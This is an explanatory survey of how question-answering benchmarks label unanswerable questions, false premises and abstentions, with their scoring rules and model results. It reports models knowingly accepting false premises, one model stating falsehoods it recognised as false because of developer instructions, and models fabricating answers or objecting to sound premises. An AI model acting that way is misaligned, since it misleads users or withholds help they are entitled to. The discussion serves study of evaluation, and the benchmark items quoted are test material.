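The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's impossible questions had the passage in front of them and knew it held no answer. Someone who types a question into a search engine doesn't know the answer, or whether the page that comes back will contain it. Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) point out in *TyDi QA* that this affects how questions are worded. People who want to know something often leave out details, so "What is sugar made from?" could be a request for a chemical formula or for the name of a plant. They also can't borrow words from a text they haven't seen. Clark and colleagues counted the less common words that questions shared with the text around their answers. English questions taken from SQuAD shared 1.52 such words on average, while those in TyDi QA shared 0.38.

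When people ask questions without knowing the answers, a system gains less from matching words in the question to words in the text. The dataset's builders also don't need to invent unanswerable questions, because one person asks a question, another looks for the answer in a particular text, and some of these searches fail.

### Five datasets

For *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), Microsoft took about a million questions from the logs of its search engine, Bing. Bing supplied about ten passages for each question, and a paid editor either wrote an answer from them or marked the question unanswerable. In the 2018 version, a system had to return "No Answer Present" for the unanswerable questions. An early baseline, trained only on passages that contained answers, couldn't tell when to do this. It scored 0.150 on a measure of word overlap with the editors' answers, compared with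 0.737 for the best of five human attempts.

*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) based each conversation on a section of a Wikipedia article. The crowdworker asking the questions, the "student", saw only the section's title and the article's opening paragraph. The "teacher" saw the section and replied with a phrase from it or with "no answer". In one conversation about the Norman invasion of Ireland, the student asked whether invasions were common and who led this one, and the section covered neither. Four more workers answered each development and test question. Choi and colleagues accepted "no answer" only when most of the five workers chose it, because a careless worker could finish quickly by always choosing it.

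Google built the other two large datasets. Natural Questions pairs each Google search with a Wikipedia page. For TyDi QA, which covers 11 languages, Clark and colleagues showed people the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write down anything it made them curious about. "Apple is a fruit" might lead someone to ask "What disease did Steve Jobs die of?" The researchers then used Google to search Wikipedia for each question and gave annotators the top result.

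QASPER, the smallest of the five, has 5,049 questions about research papers on language processing. For *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) recruited people who regularly read such papers. These people read a paper's title and abstract, then wrote questions they expected the rest of the paper to answer. Other readers looked for the answers, and when several read the same paper, they agreed 90% of the time on whether it contained an answer. A system's score is based on its best match with any reader's response, so when readers disagree about whether there is an answer, the system can earn full marks by either answering or declining.

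| Dataset | Who asked | Where the answer had to be | Share with no answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Bing users | About ten passages | 38% (training), 45% (development) | Word overlap with an editor's answer |
| QuAC | Crowdworkers in conversation | One section of an article | 20% | Word overlap, with full marks for correctly declining |
| Natural Questions | Google users | One Wikipedia page | 51% | F1, with no points for correctly declining |
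| TyDi QA | Paid writers following their curiosity | One Wikipedia page | 24% to 76%, depending on the language | F1, with no points for correctly declining |
| QASPER | Readers of research papers | One paper | 10% | Word overlap with any reader's response |

The share of unanswerable questions seems to depend on how much the person asking knew about the source. QASPER's question writers had read the paper's abstract and could guess what the paper would cover, while a Google user had no particular page in mind. QuAC ended a conversation after more than two unanswerable questions, and its share would probably have been higher without that rule.

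### Turning disagreement into a label

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from searches of at least eight words that several people had made within a short time. They used simple rules to pick out the questions and kept those with a Wikipedia page among Google's top five results. Annotators, about 50 in all, then took each question through three steps, in an average of 80 seconds.

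1. Before seeing the page, the annotator decided whether the question was a clear request for a fact. They rejected 14% of the questions, for example because they were ambiguous, asked for an opinion or clearly assumed something false.
2. The annotator looked for the first paragraph, table or list on the page that contained the whole answer. For 37% of the questions, they found none. An answer spread over several paragraphs didn't count.
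3. The annotator looked for a short answer within that paragraph, table or list. They found one, or a plain yes or no, for 36% of the questions.

The 51% of questions labeled as having no answer failed at the first or second step. The label therefore covers both questions rejected before anyone looked for an answer and questions that one page did not answer.

Annotators often disagreed about whether a page contained an answer. To study this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took 139 questions for which one annotator had marked an answer and gave each to 24 more annotators. Four experts judged the original answers and found 59% clearly correct, 31% correct but debatable and 10% wrong. One debatable answer was to the question of who was the first person to see Earth from space. The page states that Yuri Gagarin was the first human in outer space, but a reader could object that his capsule might not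 have had a window. Debatable answers like this accounted for much of the disagreement.

When at least 40% of the 25 annotators had found an answer, the experts accepted the original answer in 114 of 122 cases. They also seem to have accepted it in 11 of the 17 cases where fewer annotators had found one. (Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that 11 of these 17 answers were wrong, but 6 is the only number that fits their percentages.) Annotators who find an answer may therefore be right even when most find none, although answers tended to be wrong when fewer than 20% of annotators had found one.

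This is a reason not to settle the matter by majority vote. In the development and test sets, five annotators labelled each question, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted it as answerable if at least two found an answer. Suppose that a share r of all annotators would find an answer on the page. The probability that the question counts as answerable is

1 − (1 − r)⁵ − 5r(1 − r)⁴,

where the subtracted terms are the chances that none or only one of the five finds an answer. TyDi QA requires two out of three annotators, and QuAC three out of five. The table gives the probability under each rule.

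| Annotators who would find an answer | Natural Questions (2 of 5) | TyDi QA (2 of 3) | QuAC (3 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 10% | 6% |
| 40% | 66% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 91% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 94% |

If 40% of annotators would find an answer, the question would probably count as answerable under the first rule and unanswerable under the other two.

The rule also determines when a system should answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculate that a system maximises accuracy by answering when it estimates that more than about 31% of annotators would mark its answer, assuming that everyone who finds an answer marks the same one. But each training question has only one annotator. A system that learns to give the more likely training label will decline whenever it estimates that fewer than 50% would find an answer, so it will decline too often on the test.

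### Why declining earned no points

As on SQuAD 2.0, declining every question would have given an accuracy of about 50%. The official score avoids this by giving no credit for correct abstentions. It is the F1 of precision, the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of answerable questions that it answers correctly. If a system gives a answers, c of them correct, on a test with n answerable questions, then

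F1 = 2c / (a + n).

A correct abstention helps only by keeping a wrong answer out of a. One more answer, with probability p of being correct, adds 2p on average to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. It therefore raises F1 only if

p > F1 / 2.

The best of the first baselines had an F1 of 0.55 for paragraph-length answers, so it should have given an answer whenever that answer had more than a 27.5% chance of being right. For a combination of 20 annotators, which scored 0.87, the threshold would be about 44%. Weaker systems do best by guessing more, as with CLEF's c@1. The threshold never exceeds 50%, so this score can't represent cases where a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

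The training data had a similar imbalance. *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (2019) describes a system that split the long pages into smaller pieces, about 98% of which contained no answer. Its developers kept only one in 50 of the pieces without an answer, so that the system trained on roughly equal numbers of pieces with and without answers.

### Was the question unanswerable, or did the search fail?

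In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Akari Asai and Eunsol Choi examined why these questions had no answer. They took 450 questions from Natural Questions and 350 questions in five languages from TyDi QA, choosing only those for which no annotator had found an answer. They and five native speakers then searched the web for answers and sorted the questions by why they had gone unanswered.

| Why the question had no answer | Natural Questions | TyDi QA, range over five languages |
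|---|---|---|
| A simple fact that wasn't on the page | 25% | 50% to 74% |
| Needed a longer explanation than any one paragraph gave | 20% | 0% to 11% |
| Needed facts from several paragraphs or pages | 6% | 0% to 32% |
| Too vague or subjective | 38% | 2% to 14% |
| Assumed something false | 3% | 0% to 6% |
| Had an answer on the page that annotators missed | 8% | 1% to 18% |

Asai and Choi call the first three causes "retrieval misses", which together account for 51% of the Natural Questions sample. The name fits the first cause best, because the other two also reflect the rule that a single paragraph must contain the whole answer, so finding a better page wouldn't always have helped. About three-quarters of the simple facts in the Natural Questions sample, such as the DVD release date of a television series, could be found only outside Wikipedia, but in Japanese two-thirds were on a different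 Wikipedia page from the one Google had returned.

The 8% figure for missed answers is probably too low for the dataset as a whole, because an answer that every annotator missed is rarer than one that some of them missed. When Clark and colleagues had experts check 200 TyDi QA questions in Finnish and Russian, 85% of annotators' no-answer labels were correct. In the other 15%, the annotator had missed an answer.

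Asai and Choi also measured how much errors in predicting which questions were answerable lowered systems' scores. They gave each system the correct answer type for every question: short, paragraph-length only, or none. For paragraph-length answers, this raised the F1 of ETC, one of the best systems on Natural Questions, from 75.8 to 84.6, compared with 73.4 for a single annotator. On TyDi QA, it raised a multilingual BERT model's F1 from 65.2 to 78.5. Both systems often chose the right paragraph but wrongly predicted whether the question had an answer.

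On whether a question had an answer, ETC matched the official Natural Questions label 82.5% of the time, while a leading SQuAD 2.0 system matched its own test's labels 94.1% of the time. Better reading could not have closed the whole gap, because the Natural Questions labels were uncertain. Two annotators agreed only 79% of the time. ETC wrongly answered only 7% of vague questions, but 24% of those asking for a simple fact that wasn't on the page. Given the question "who sang the song angel of my life" and a page about Billy Joel's "My Life", it confidently answered Billy Joel. It also answered 49% of the questions whose answers the annotators had missed, and these answers were marked wrong even when they were correct.

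MS MARCO's labels depended even more on the search. Gupta and MacAvaney (2022), in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, read 150 of its unanswered questions and found only four that were badly formed. Another 20 had an answer in the passages that the editor had seen. Gupta and MacAvaney then used four other ranking programs to search the dataset's full collection of 8.8 million passages for answers to 50 of the remaining questions. Each program ranked an answer in its top ten for 28 to 34 of them, and together the programs found answers to 35, in passages that Bing had retrieved for other people's questions.

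Giving annotators more to search had a similar effect on Natural Questions. *MKQA* (2020) describes how annotators who could search the whole web relabeled questions from that dataset. The share that had no answer or needed a long one fell from 63% to 32.4%.

"Unanswerable" in these datasets therefore often means that annotators found no answer in the source they searched, even if the question has one, so the label can become meaningless when the source changes. When Roberts and colleagues gave a language model the questions without the Wikipedia pages, it had no way to predict which ones the annotators had found unanswerable, so they reported only recall.

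Training on these labels can also teach a system to reject questions that a broader search might answer. Some of the questions that models rejected most easily asked for a list or a maximum, such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world". Annotators often marked these as unanswerable because no single paragraph was enough. A system can learn to decline such questions from their wording alone, and may keep declining them even if it later becomes able to combine several pages.

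Dropping the unanswered questions causes a different problem. MS MARCO's most popular task, ranking passages by how well they answer a question, leaves them out, so systems train and compete only on questions for which Bing had already found an answer.

### Systems that do their own searching

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. If the documents don't help, some systems can search again. If a search fails, the answer might be on a page the system hasn't fetched, or there might be no answer.

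SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, included a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) task in 2026. Systems had to continue conversations about finance, cloud software, government and Wikipedia topics. Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026) explain in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* that the available documents did not contain enough evidence to answer some questions completely. According to IBM's *MTRAGEval* page, the training data showed which questions were answerable, but the organisers withheld this information during the evaluation. Teams could also enter a version with the passages supplied, so a poor search could not explain a wrong answer.

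The published rankings show little about abstention. Meng (2026) reports in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* finishing 15th of 29 teams on an average of relevance and faithfulness to the documents. That average doesn't measure how often a system correctly declined to answer. The organisers also released a benchmark of 666 conversations, and Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) report in *MTRAG-UN* that models still do poorly on the benchmark's unanswerable questions.

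In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested whether searching makes models less willing to decline to answer. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because the answer was unknown, the premise was false or a detail was missing. The other half were answerable questions matched to these by length and topic. For example, they matched "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" They gave the questions to nine language models, with and without a tool that could search Wikipedia up to ten times.

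With the search tool, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the share of unanswerable questions they declined fell from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight dropped only 2.5 points on average, and Kimi K2 declined slightly more often with search. Searching therefore made most of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, only modestly worse at declining unanswerable questions.

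The extra cost of search was more consistent. Xie and colleagues counted the text each model read and wrote, added a charge for every search, and divided the total by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. Access to search doubled the average cost per correct response. They also varied how many searches one model, o4-mini, could make. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches. With more searches, it declined fewer unanswerable questions and its costs kept rising.

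When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of other text for six of the models, the models mostly searched more. The cost per correct response rose to 3.6 times its previous level, but the share of unanswerable questions the models declined barely changed, from 50.2% to 50.1%. The noisy collection still contained some relevant text, since the models answered 70.1% of the answerable questions correctly, well above their average without search.

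The content of the documents made a larger difference. For unanswerable questions, Xie and colleagues used a language model to separate documents that seemed to support an answer from those that indicated there wasn't one. A model declined to answer 16% to 20% of the time when it found only the first kind, compared with 89% to 99% when it found only the second. Part of this gap may come from the questions themselves, because an obviously impossible question is more likely to have a page explaining why. People seldom write pages about what nobody knows, and the second kind made up only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind for every question raised the rate of declining by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low.

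Giving the six models a few examples of good abstentions worked better. They declined to answer 63.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%, while their accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, this raises the share of correct responses from 60.8% to 66.5%. But if these rates held elsewhere, the examples would help only when more than 12% of the questions were unanswerable. In QASPER, where 10% are, they would slightly lower the score.

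## What should a system do when the question assumes something false?

A better search doesn't help when a question has a false premise. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" assumes that a linguist did, so any name would be wrong. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) lists kinds of wording that commonly carry presuppositions. "Who did Jane talk to?" assumes that Jane talked to someone, and "Fred's sister" assumes that Fred has a sister.

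A system can respond to a question with a false presupposition by answering anyway, declining to answer, or correcting the premise. In January 2021, Google answered anyway when asked which linguist invented the lightbulb, returning Thomas Edison. Bing did the same when it gave 1896 as the year Marie Curie discovered uranium, which she did not discover. A system that corrects the premise would reply that no linguist invented the lightbulb.

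Replying "I don't know" avoids a false answer but can still mislead, because the person may think an answer exists and keep looking for it.

### Naming the failed assumption

Computer scientists were working on this problem long before TREC. In 1978 Jerrold Kaplan of the University of Pennsylvania described CO-OP, a program that answered English questions from a database, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*. Most programs of this kind returned whatever entries matched the question, or an empty list if none did. Kaplan illustrates the resulting problem, which he calls "stonewalling", with an imagined exchange. A user asks one of these programs which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and it replies "Nil". In response to two more questions, it says that nobody failed the course and that nobody passed it. The user learns that the course wasn't given that term only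 by asking about that directly in the fourth question.

Every one of those replies was correct, so a test that checks only correctness would have given the program a perfect score. Kaplan's definitions explain how this can happen. A question presupposes a claim if every direct answer implies it. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes lessons, and if he doesn't, no day is correct. A question presumes a claim if all but one of its direct answers imply it. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took the exams. If Sandy didn't, "No" is correct, but the person asking will probably conclude that Sandy failed.

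CO-OP could correct both kinds of mistake using only the database and the structure of the question. It treated "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" as a chain of four sets: students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If the whole query returned nothing, the program ran each of the nine shorter connected parts of the chain as a separate query and looked for the smallest one that also returned nothing. If the database held no linguistics courses, it replied, "I don't know of any linguistics courses." These checks ran only after a failed search, so they didn't slow down successful ones.

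This worked because a database of courses is supposed to be complete and a false assumption usually produced an empty result. Neither is true when a system answers from ordinary text. A search for the linguist who invented the lightbulb will find many pages about Edison. Kim and colleagues also point out that texts rarely include negative facts, such as "no linguist invented the lightbulb."

### How common are false premises?

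Kim and colleagues examined 100 questions from Natural Questions that began with words such as "who" or "what" and that all five annotators had found unanswerable. For 30 of them, two researchers agreed that the Wikipedia page failed to support something the question assumed. Questions that begin with such words make up about 69% of the development set, so Kim and colleagues estimated that failed presuppositions explain about 21% of its unanswerable questions.

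Asai and Choi had attributed only 3% to a false assumption in the same dataset, but Kim and colleagues counted any assumption that the page didn't confirm, whether or not it was false. One person asked for the stock symbol for Mars candy, but Mars has no stock symbol because it is not publicly traded. Another asked where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. The page on the squirrel gives no sign that anyone sells them, though someone might.

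False premises are more common in questions from internet forums. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected 8,466 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found a false presupposition in 26% of them. By the same definition, they estimated that fewer than 5% of the questions in Natural Questions contain one, probably because its builders had filtered the questions heavily.

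Some of the false assumptions in Reddit questions are easy to spot. "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" assumes that power plants store current, and they don't. Others are implicit in the reasoning. One person asked how anything ever moves if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The question assumes that both forces act on the same object, although it never mentions objects.

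Experts also ask questions that assume something false. Yu and colleagues looked at 48 unanswerable questions from QASPER, whose question writers regularly read research papers, and found false presuppositions in a quarter of them. One question asked how many annotators took part in a project that had used none.

### Do people want to be corrected?

Kim and colleagues tested this with 100 questions that had no answer because of a failed presupposition. Five raters, recruited through an internal Google platform, compared four replies to each question, two at a time:

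- a bare statement that the question is unanswerable
- the same statement followed by the assumption that the system could not verify
- the same statement followed by a random sentence from a related Wikipedia article, as a check that raters didn't just prefer longer replies
- the answer from an existing system that searched all of Wikipedia, reworded so that it read well

Raters preferred the second reply to each of the others, especially to the bare statement. But every question in the study contained a false assumption, and the researchers had identified it by hand, so it was always the right one. The study therefore shows that people like good corrections, but it didn't test how much they would mind a system that wrongly corrected them.

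### Finding the mistake and explaining it

CREPE can measure that second problem because about three-quarters of its questions contain no false presupposition. Two annotators read each question alongside the most upvoted comment below it and judged whether the comment identified a false presupposition. A third annotator settled disagreements.

The detection score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for questions with false presuppositions and the F1 for valid ones. A system that labels every question as having a false presupposition scores 20.0, and one that labels every question as valid scores 42.9.

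| System or person | Score on the test set |
|---|---|
| Classifier given only the question | 66.9 |
| Best classifier given the question and Wikipedia passages | 67.1 |
| Classifier given the question and the upvoted comment | 75.6 |
| People who searched the web | 70.9 |
| People given the upvoted comment | 85.1 |

The Wikipedia passages made almost no difference, so the second classifier probably relied on the wording of the question about as much as the first did. The people who searched the web did only about four points better. Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the searchers' errors and found that only 11% came from failing to find evidence. The label was debatable in 43%, and websites contradicted each other in another 23%. A system could therefore lose many points on CREPE for reasonable judgments.

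CREPE also tests whether a system can explain the mistake. Every question in this part has a false presupposition, and the system must write out both the presupposition and a correction. Yu and colleagues first measured how many words the output shared with what annotators wrote. Raters then scored 200 outputs per system from 0 to 3. To score high, a correction had to give some justification, not just deny the presupposition.

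Human raters gave the annotators' own corrections an average of 2.7. The best system that was given the upvoted comment averaged 1.9, and systems that had to find their own evidence averaged 0.6. Those systems often just put "It is not the case that" in front of a statement, and in about half of all outputs the supposedly false presupposition was true. Word-overlap scores hid much of this weakness. Corrections from one system that humans rated 0.6 scored 28.4 on overlap, compared with 38.0 for the system rated 1.9. Human ratings have problems too, since two raters comparing the same pair of corrections agreed only 63% of the time.

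Yu and colleagues also tried a version of GPT-3, then the leading family of language models, on a few questions. It wrote fluently about Newton's laws but did not mention that the equal and opposite forces act on different objects.

### Three more ways to build the test

(QA)², a dataset that Najoung Kim and others released in 2022, contains roughly 600 real search-engine queries, half of which make a questionable assumption. Human raters judged whether each complete reply was acceptable, so a system could lose credit for missing a bad assumption or for objecting to a good one. Models of the time did poorly on the half with questionable assumptions.

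For FalseQA (2023), by contrast, people wrote questions with false premises to order, explained what was wrong with each, and then revised it into a similar question with a sound premise. The many matched pairs make it easy to catch a system that objects indiscriminately, but the questions can be unlike anything a person would ask. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reused 687 questions of each kind and found "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" labeled both unanswerable and answerable. The researchers reworded the answerable copy and decided not to treat the dataset as a clean benchmark.

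FreshQA, which Google researchers and others also released in 2023, has 600 questions in four groups. Three groups contain ordinary questions, sorted by how quickly their answers change, and the fourth contains questions with false premises. A reply to a false-premise question earns credit only if it points out the false premise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a made-up answer. A system that objects to every question loses credit on the other three groups. All the 2023 models in the original tests did poorly on the false-premise questions, but their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

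### What newer models do

AI developers now publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic has included false-premise questions since at least its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 presents each false premise in two ways. One question asks directly whether something exists, and the other assumes it does, for example by asking how people usually apply it. A model gets credit only if it rejects the premise both times.

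*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an April 2026 Anthropic card, gives scores of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did best, followed by Mythos 5, with Mythos Preview behind both.

This score counts two different failures equally, though they need different remedies. A model that accepts the false premise both when asked about it directly and when a question assumes it may not know that the premise is false. A model that rejects the premise only when asked directly does know, and Anthropic calls this behavior dishonest. Because every premise scored is false, a model that rejected every premise would get 100%.

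Anthropic also gave the models science and mathematics problems in which the user suggested a wrong answer and sometimes pressed the model to accept it. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached the correct answer more often than the Opus models. However, the suggestion was always wrong, so the best policy was to ignore it, and the test can't detect a model that argues with users who are right.

A third set of 500 prompts refers to things that aren't there, such as a file the user never attached or a conversation that never took place. The right response is to ask for whatever is missing. Mythos 5 avoided inventing it 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 94% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic links the lower rate to Mythos 5's greater readiness to attempt an answer, which had also made it more accurate on factual questions.

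Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, list no false-premise test. But the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, describes a related problem. When a developer's instructions called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to make them than other recent Claude models. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the claims were false but judged that they would do little harm.

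BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, is a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. In 2026, Arena, a site that ranks AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and settings. Depending on the combination, models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions.

| Model | Clearly rejected |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
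| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |

Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. For several model families, longer reasoning before replying made the result worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, including one that makes no sense.

All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would rank first. Three language models grade the replies, and they agree about 80% of the time. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the top-ranked model. A reply that identifies a problem but still engages with the question gets only a middle grade. An online critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the benchmark therefore measures a blunt style of refusal as well as the ability to detect nonsense. The objection is fair, because a person who has one detail wrong is often better served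 by a correction and an answer to the question they meant to ask.

Results on false-premise questions are easier to interpret when the system is also tested on valid ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small language model that runs on the user's own device. On 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, the model made up an answer 69.1% of the time. The reported differences from three similar models imply rates of about 26% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral. The on-device model also declined only one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%), so its occasional abstentions on false premises reflect some ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, not general caution.

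Tests made up only of questions may still overestimate how often models correct people in practice, because false claims also appear in requests for help. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) embeds them in instructions, such as a request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, four years before its actual release. It reports that routine requests like this make models less likely to correct the false claim. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) sorted false premises in questions about images into thirteen subtypes and found that models still had trouble recognising them, though special training helped considerably.

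### When the user is right

People can disagree about whether a question assumes something false. One question in CREPE asks how executives manage to sit on the boards of several large companies at once. The top comment explains that boards meet only occasionally and leave daily business to the chief executive. Annotators could not agree on whether the person asking had assumed otherwise or just wanted to know how it works. If the person just wanted to know, a system that replies "Boards don't run companies day to day" gives useful information but also corrects a mistake nobody made. It could instead state the fact without attributing an error to the user.

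Other premises are imprecise but harmless. In a trial of CO-OP on a real database, the user asked for "the contact" at NASA Headquarters, which had a separate contact for each project. The program listed them all without correcting the premise. One question in CREPE is how insects survive the winter when they live for such a short time. Some insects live much longer, so the premise is false as a generalization, but pointing this out is only part of a good answer. In 9% of the human errors that Yu and colleagues examined, the disagreement was over whether a mistake was important enough to correct.

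Whether a premise is true can also change over time. Kim and colleagues' 2021 paper gives Elizabeth II as the answer to a question about the current British monarch. A model with no information after that year would treat the premise of "How old was King Charles when he came to the throne?" as false and wrongly correct the user. A test with fixed labels will eventually penalise up-to-date models. FreshQA deals with part of this problem because its maintainers update the answers.

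Making a model object more often is much easier than making it object to the right questions. Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to challenge false premises, and gave it 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. It challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. It sometimes invented a mistake, such as claiming that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

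Wagner then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity and used it to choose which 35% of the questions would come with the instruction. The model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. When the same number of questions were chosen at random, it challenged 26% and 20%. Those figures are almost exactly 35% of 74 and of 57, which implies that the model challenged hardly anything without the instruction.

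Whether either method helps depends on how many premises are false. Half of Wagner's questions had a false premise, but only about a quarter of questions on Reddit do. In 1,000 Reddit questions, a model that always received the instruction would challenge 185 false premises and about 428 sound ones, so 70% of its objections would be mistaken. With the classifier, it would challenge about 105 false premises and about as many sound ones.

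Suppose the model would otherwise answer 60% of the sound questions correctly, but gives no correct answer whenever it objects. If any objection to a false premise earns a point, always giving the instruction gains 185 points and loses about 257, for a net loss of about 72. Using the classifier gains 105 and loses 63, for a net gain of 42.

That calculation counts every objection to a false premise as correct. Wagner used another program to judge whether the model's objections matched the corrections in CREPE, and only 53% did. If the same proportion holds with the classifier and only correct explanations earn a point, the gain falls to about 56 points against the same loss of 63, so the classifier would make the model's score slightly worse. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) similarly reports that weak checking of presuppositions lowers performance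 on question answering in general.

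## Do language models recognise unanswerable questions, and can training help?

When a language model answers from memory, there is no passage to check a no-answer claim against. Its knowledge depends on its training text, which is far too large for a person to search, and on how much of that text it retained. Two models may retain different facts, so a test designer has to try a question on a model before labelling it as beyond that model's knowledge.

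One way around this is to ask questions that nobody can answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, the first widely used test of this kind. Yin and colleagues gathered 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. Some have no settled answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe. Others ask for an opinion, such as whether the reader would rather be shot into space or explore the deepest sea. Yin and colleagues then added 2,337 answerable questions of similar meaning from existing datasets.

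A program compared each reply with a list of typical expressions of uncertainty to decide whether the model had abstained. The score was the F1 for detecting unanswerable questions. A model that declined every question would score 46.9%. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, compared with an average of 84.9% for two volunteers. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. But the score did not measure whether answers were right. GPT-4 answered only 42.6% of the answerable questions correctly, and its wrong answers to the rest did not lower its score, whereas admitting that it didn't know would have.

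The wording of SelfAware's questions also hints at whether they are answerable. Wagner found that a simple classifier that saw only the words of a question could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing. Some researchers still use the test but drop the answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, reports only how often models decline the unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

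### Twenty datasets and six kinds of question

Kirichenko and colleagues wanted to use AbstentionBench to compare the reasons why questions are unanswerable, so they left out SelfAware, which doesn't label its questions by reason. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and chose 17, including SQuAD 2.0, QASPER, FalseQA and FreshQA. They made three more from mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions, both answerable and unanswerable.

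| Kind of question | Why a model should abstain |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists, and more detail wouldn't help |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer has changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The material given with the question lacks a necessary detail |
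| Underspecified intent | The question itself leaves out what the person wants to know |

The benchmark measures precision and recall for abstentions, as TREC did for NIL. Precision was generally high, so Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. But precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable, so high precision on a benchmark is less reassuring than it seems. A model that declines 60% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones has a precision of 86% if half the questions are unanswerable, but only 40% if a tenth are.

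The models in the main comparison, most of them from 2024, recognised questions with unknown answers well but had trouble with every other kind of unanswerable question. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of unknown-answer questions and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with all patient information removed. Model size made almost no difference. Averaged over all the datasets, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

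This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, who found that larger models did better. But their questions were mostly about matters of opinion or unsolved problems, and many of their models were older and much weaker. Larger models may have learned to recognise that sort of question early on, without getting better at noticing when a detail is missing.

Pan and colleagues later tested three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, all since replaced) on questions from six of AbstentionBench's datasets. The models solved 96% to 100% of the complete mathematics problems but declined to answer only 62% to 68% of those with missing information. They abstained on 56% to 67% of the (QA)² questions with doubtful assumptions.

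Their results on stale questions are harder to interpret because AbstentionBench labels a FreshQA question as stale if its answer changed between late October and mid-December 2024. A model with more recent training data may be able to give the new answer, and would then be marked down for doing so. Claude declined 73% of the stale questions, GPT-5.2 36% and Gemini 20%. Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low score to overconfidence. Gemini, which abstained least, was also the most accurate on the questions whose answers had not changed.

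### What an 88% accurate judge can settle

Abstentions range from "I don't know" to a long answer with a caveat, so another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each reply as an abstention or not. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a sample of replies themselves and found that its classifications were 88% accurate.

If the judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions, a model with a true recall of r appears to have a recall of

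0.12 + 0.76r.

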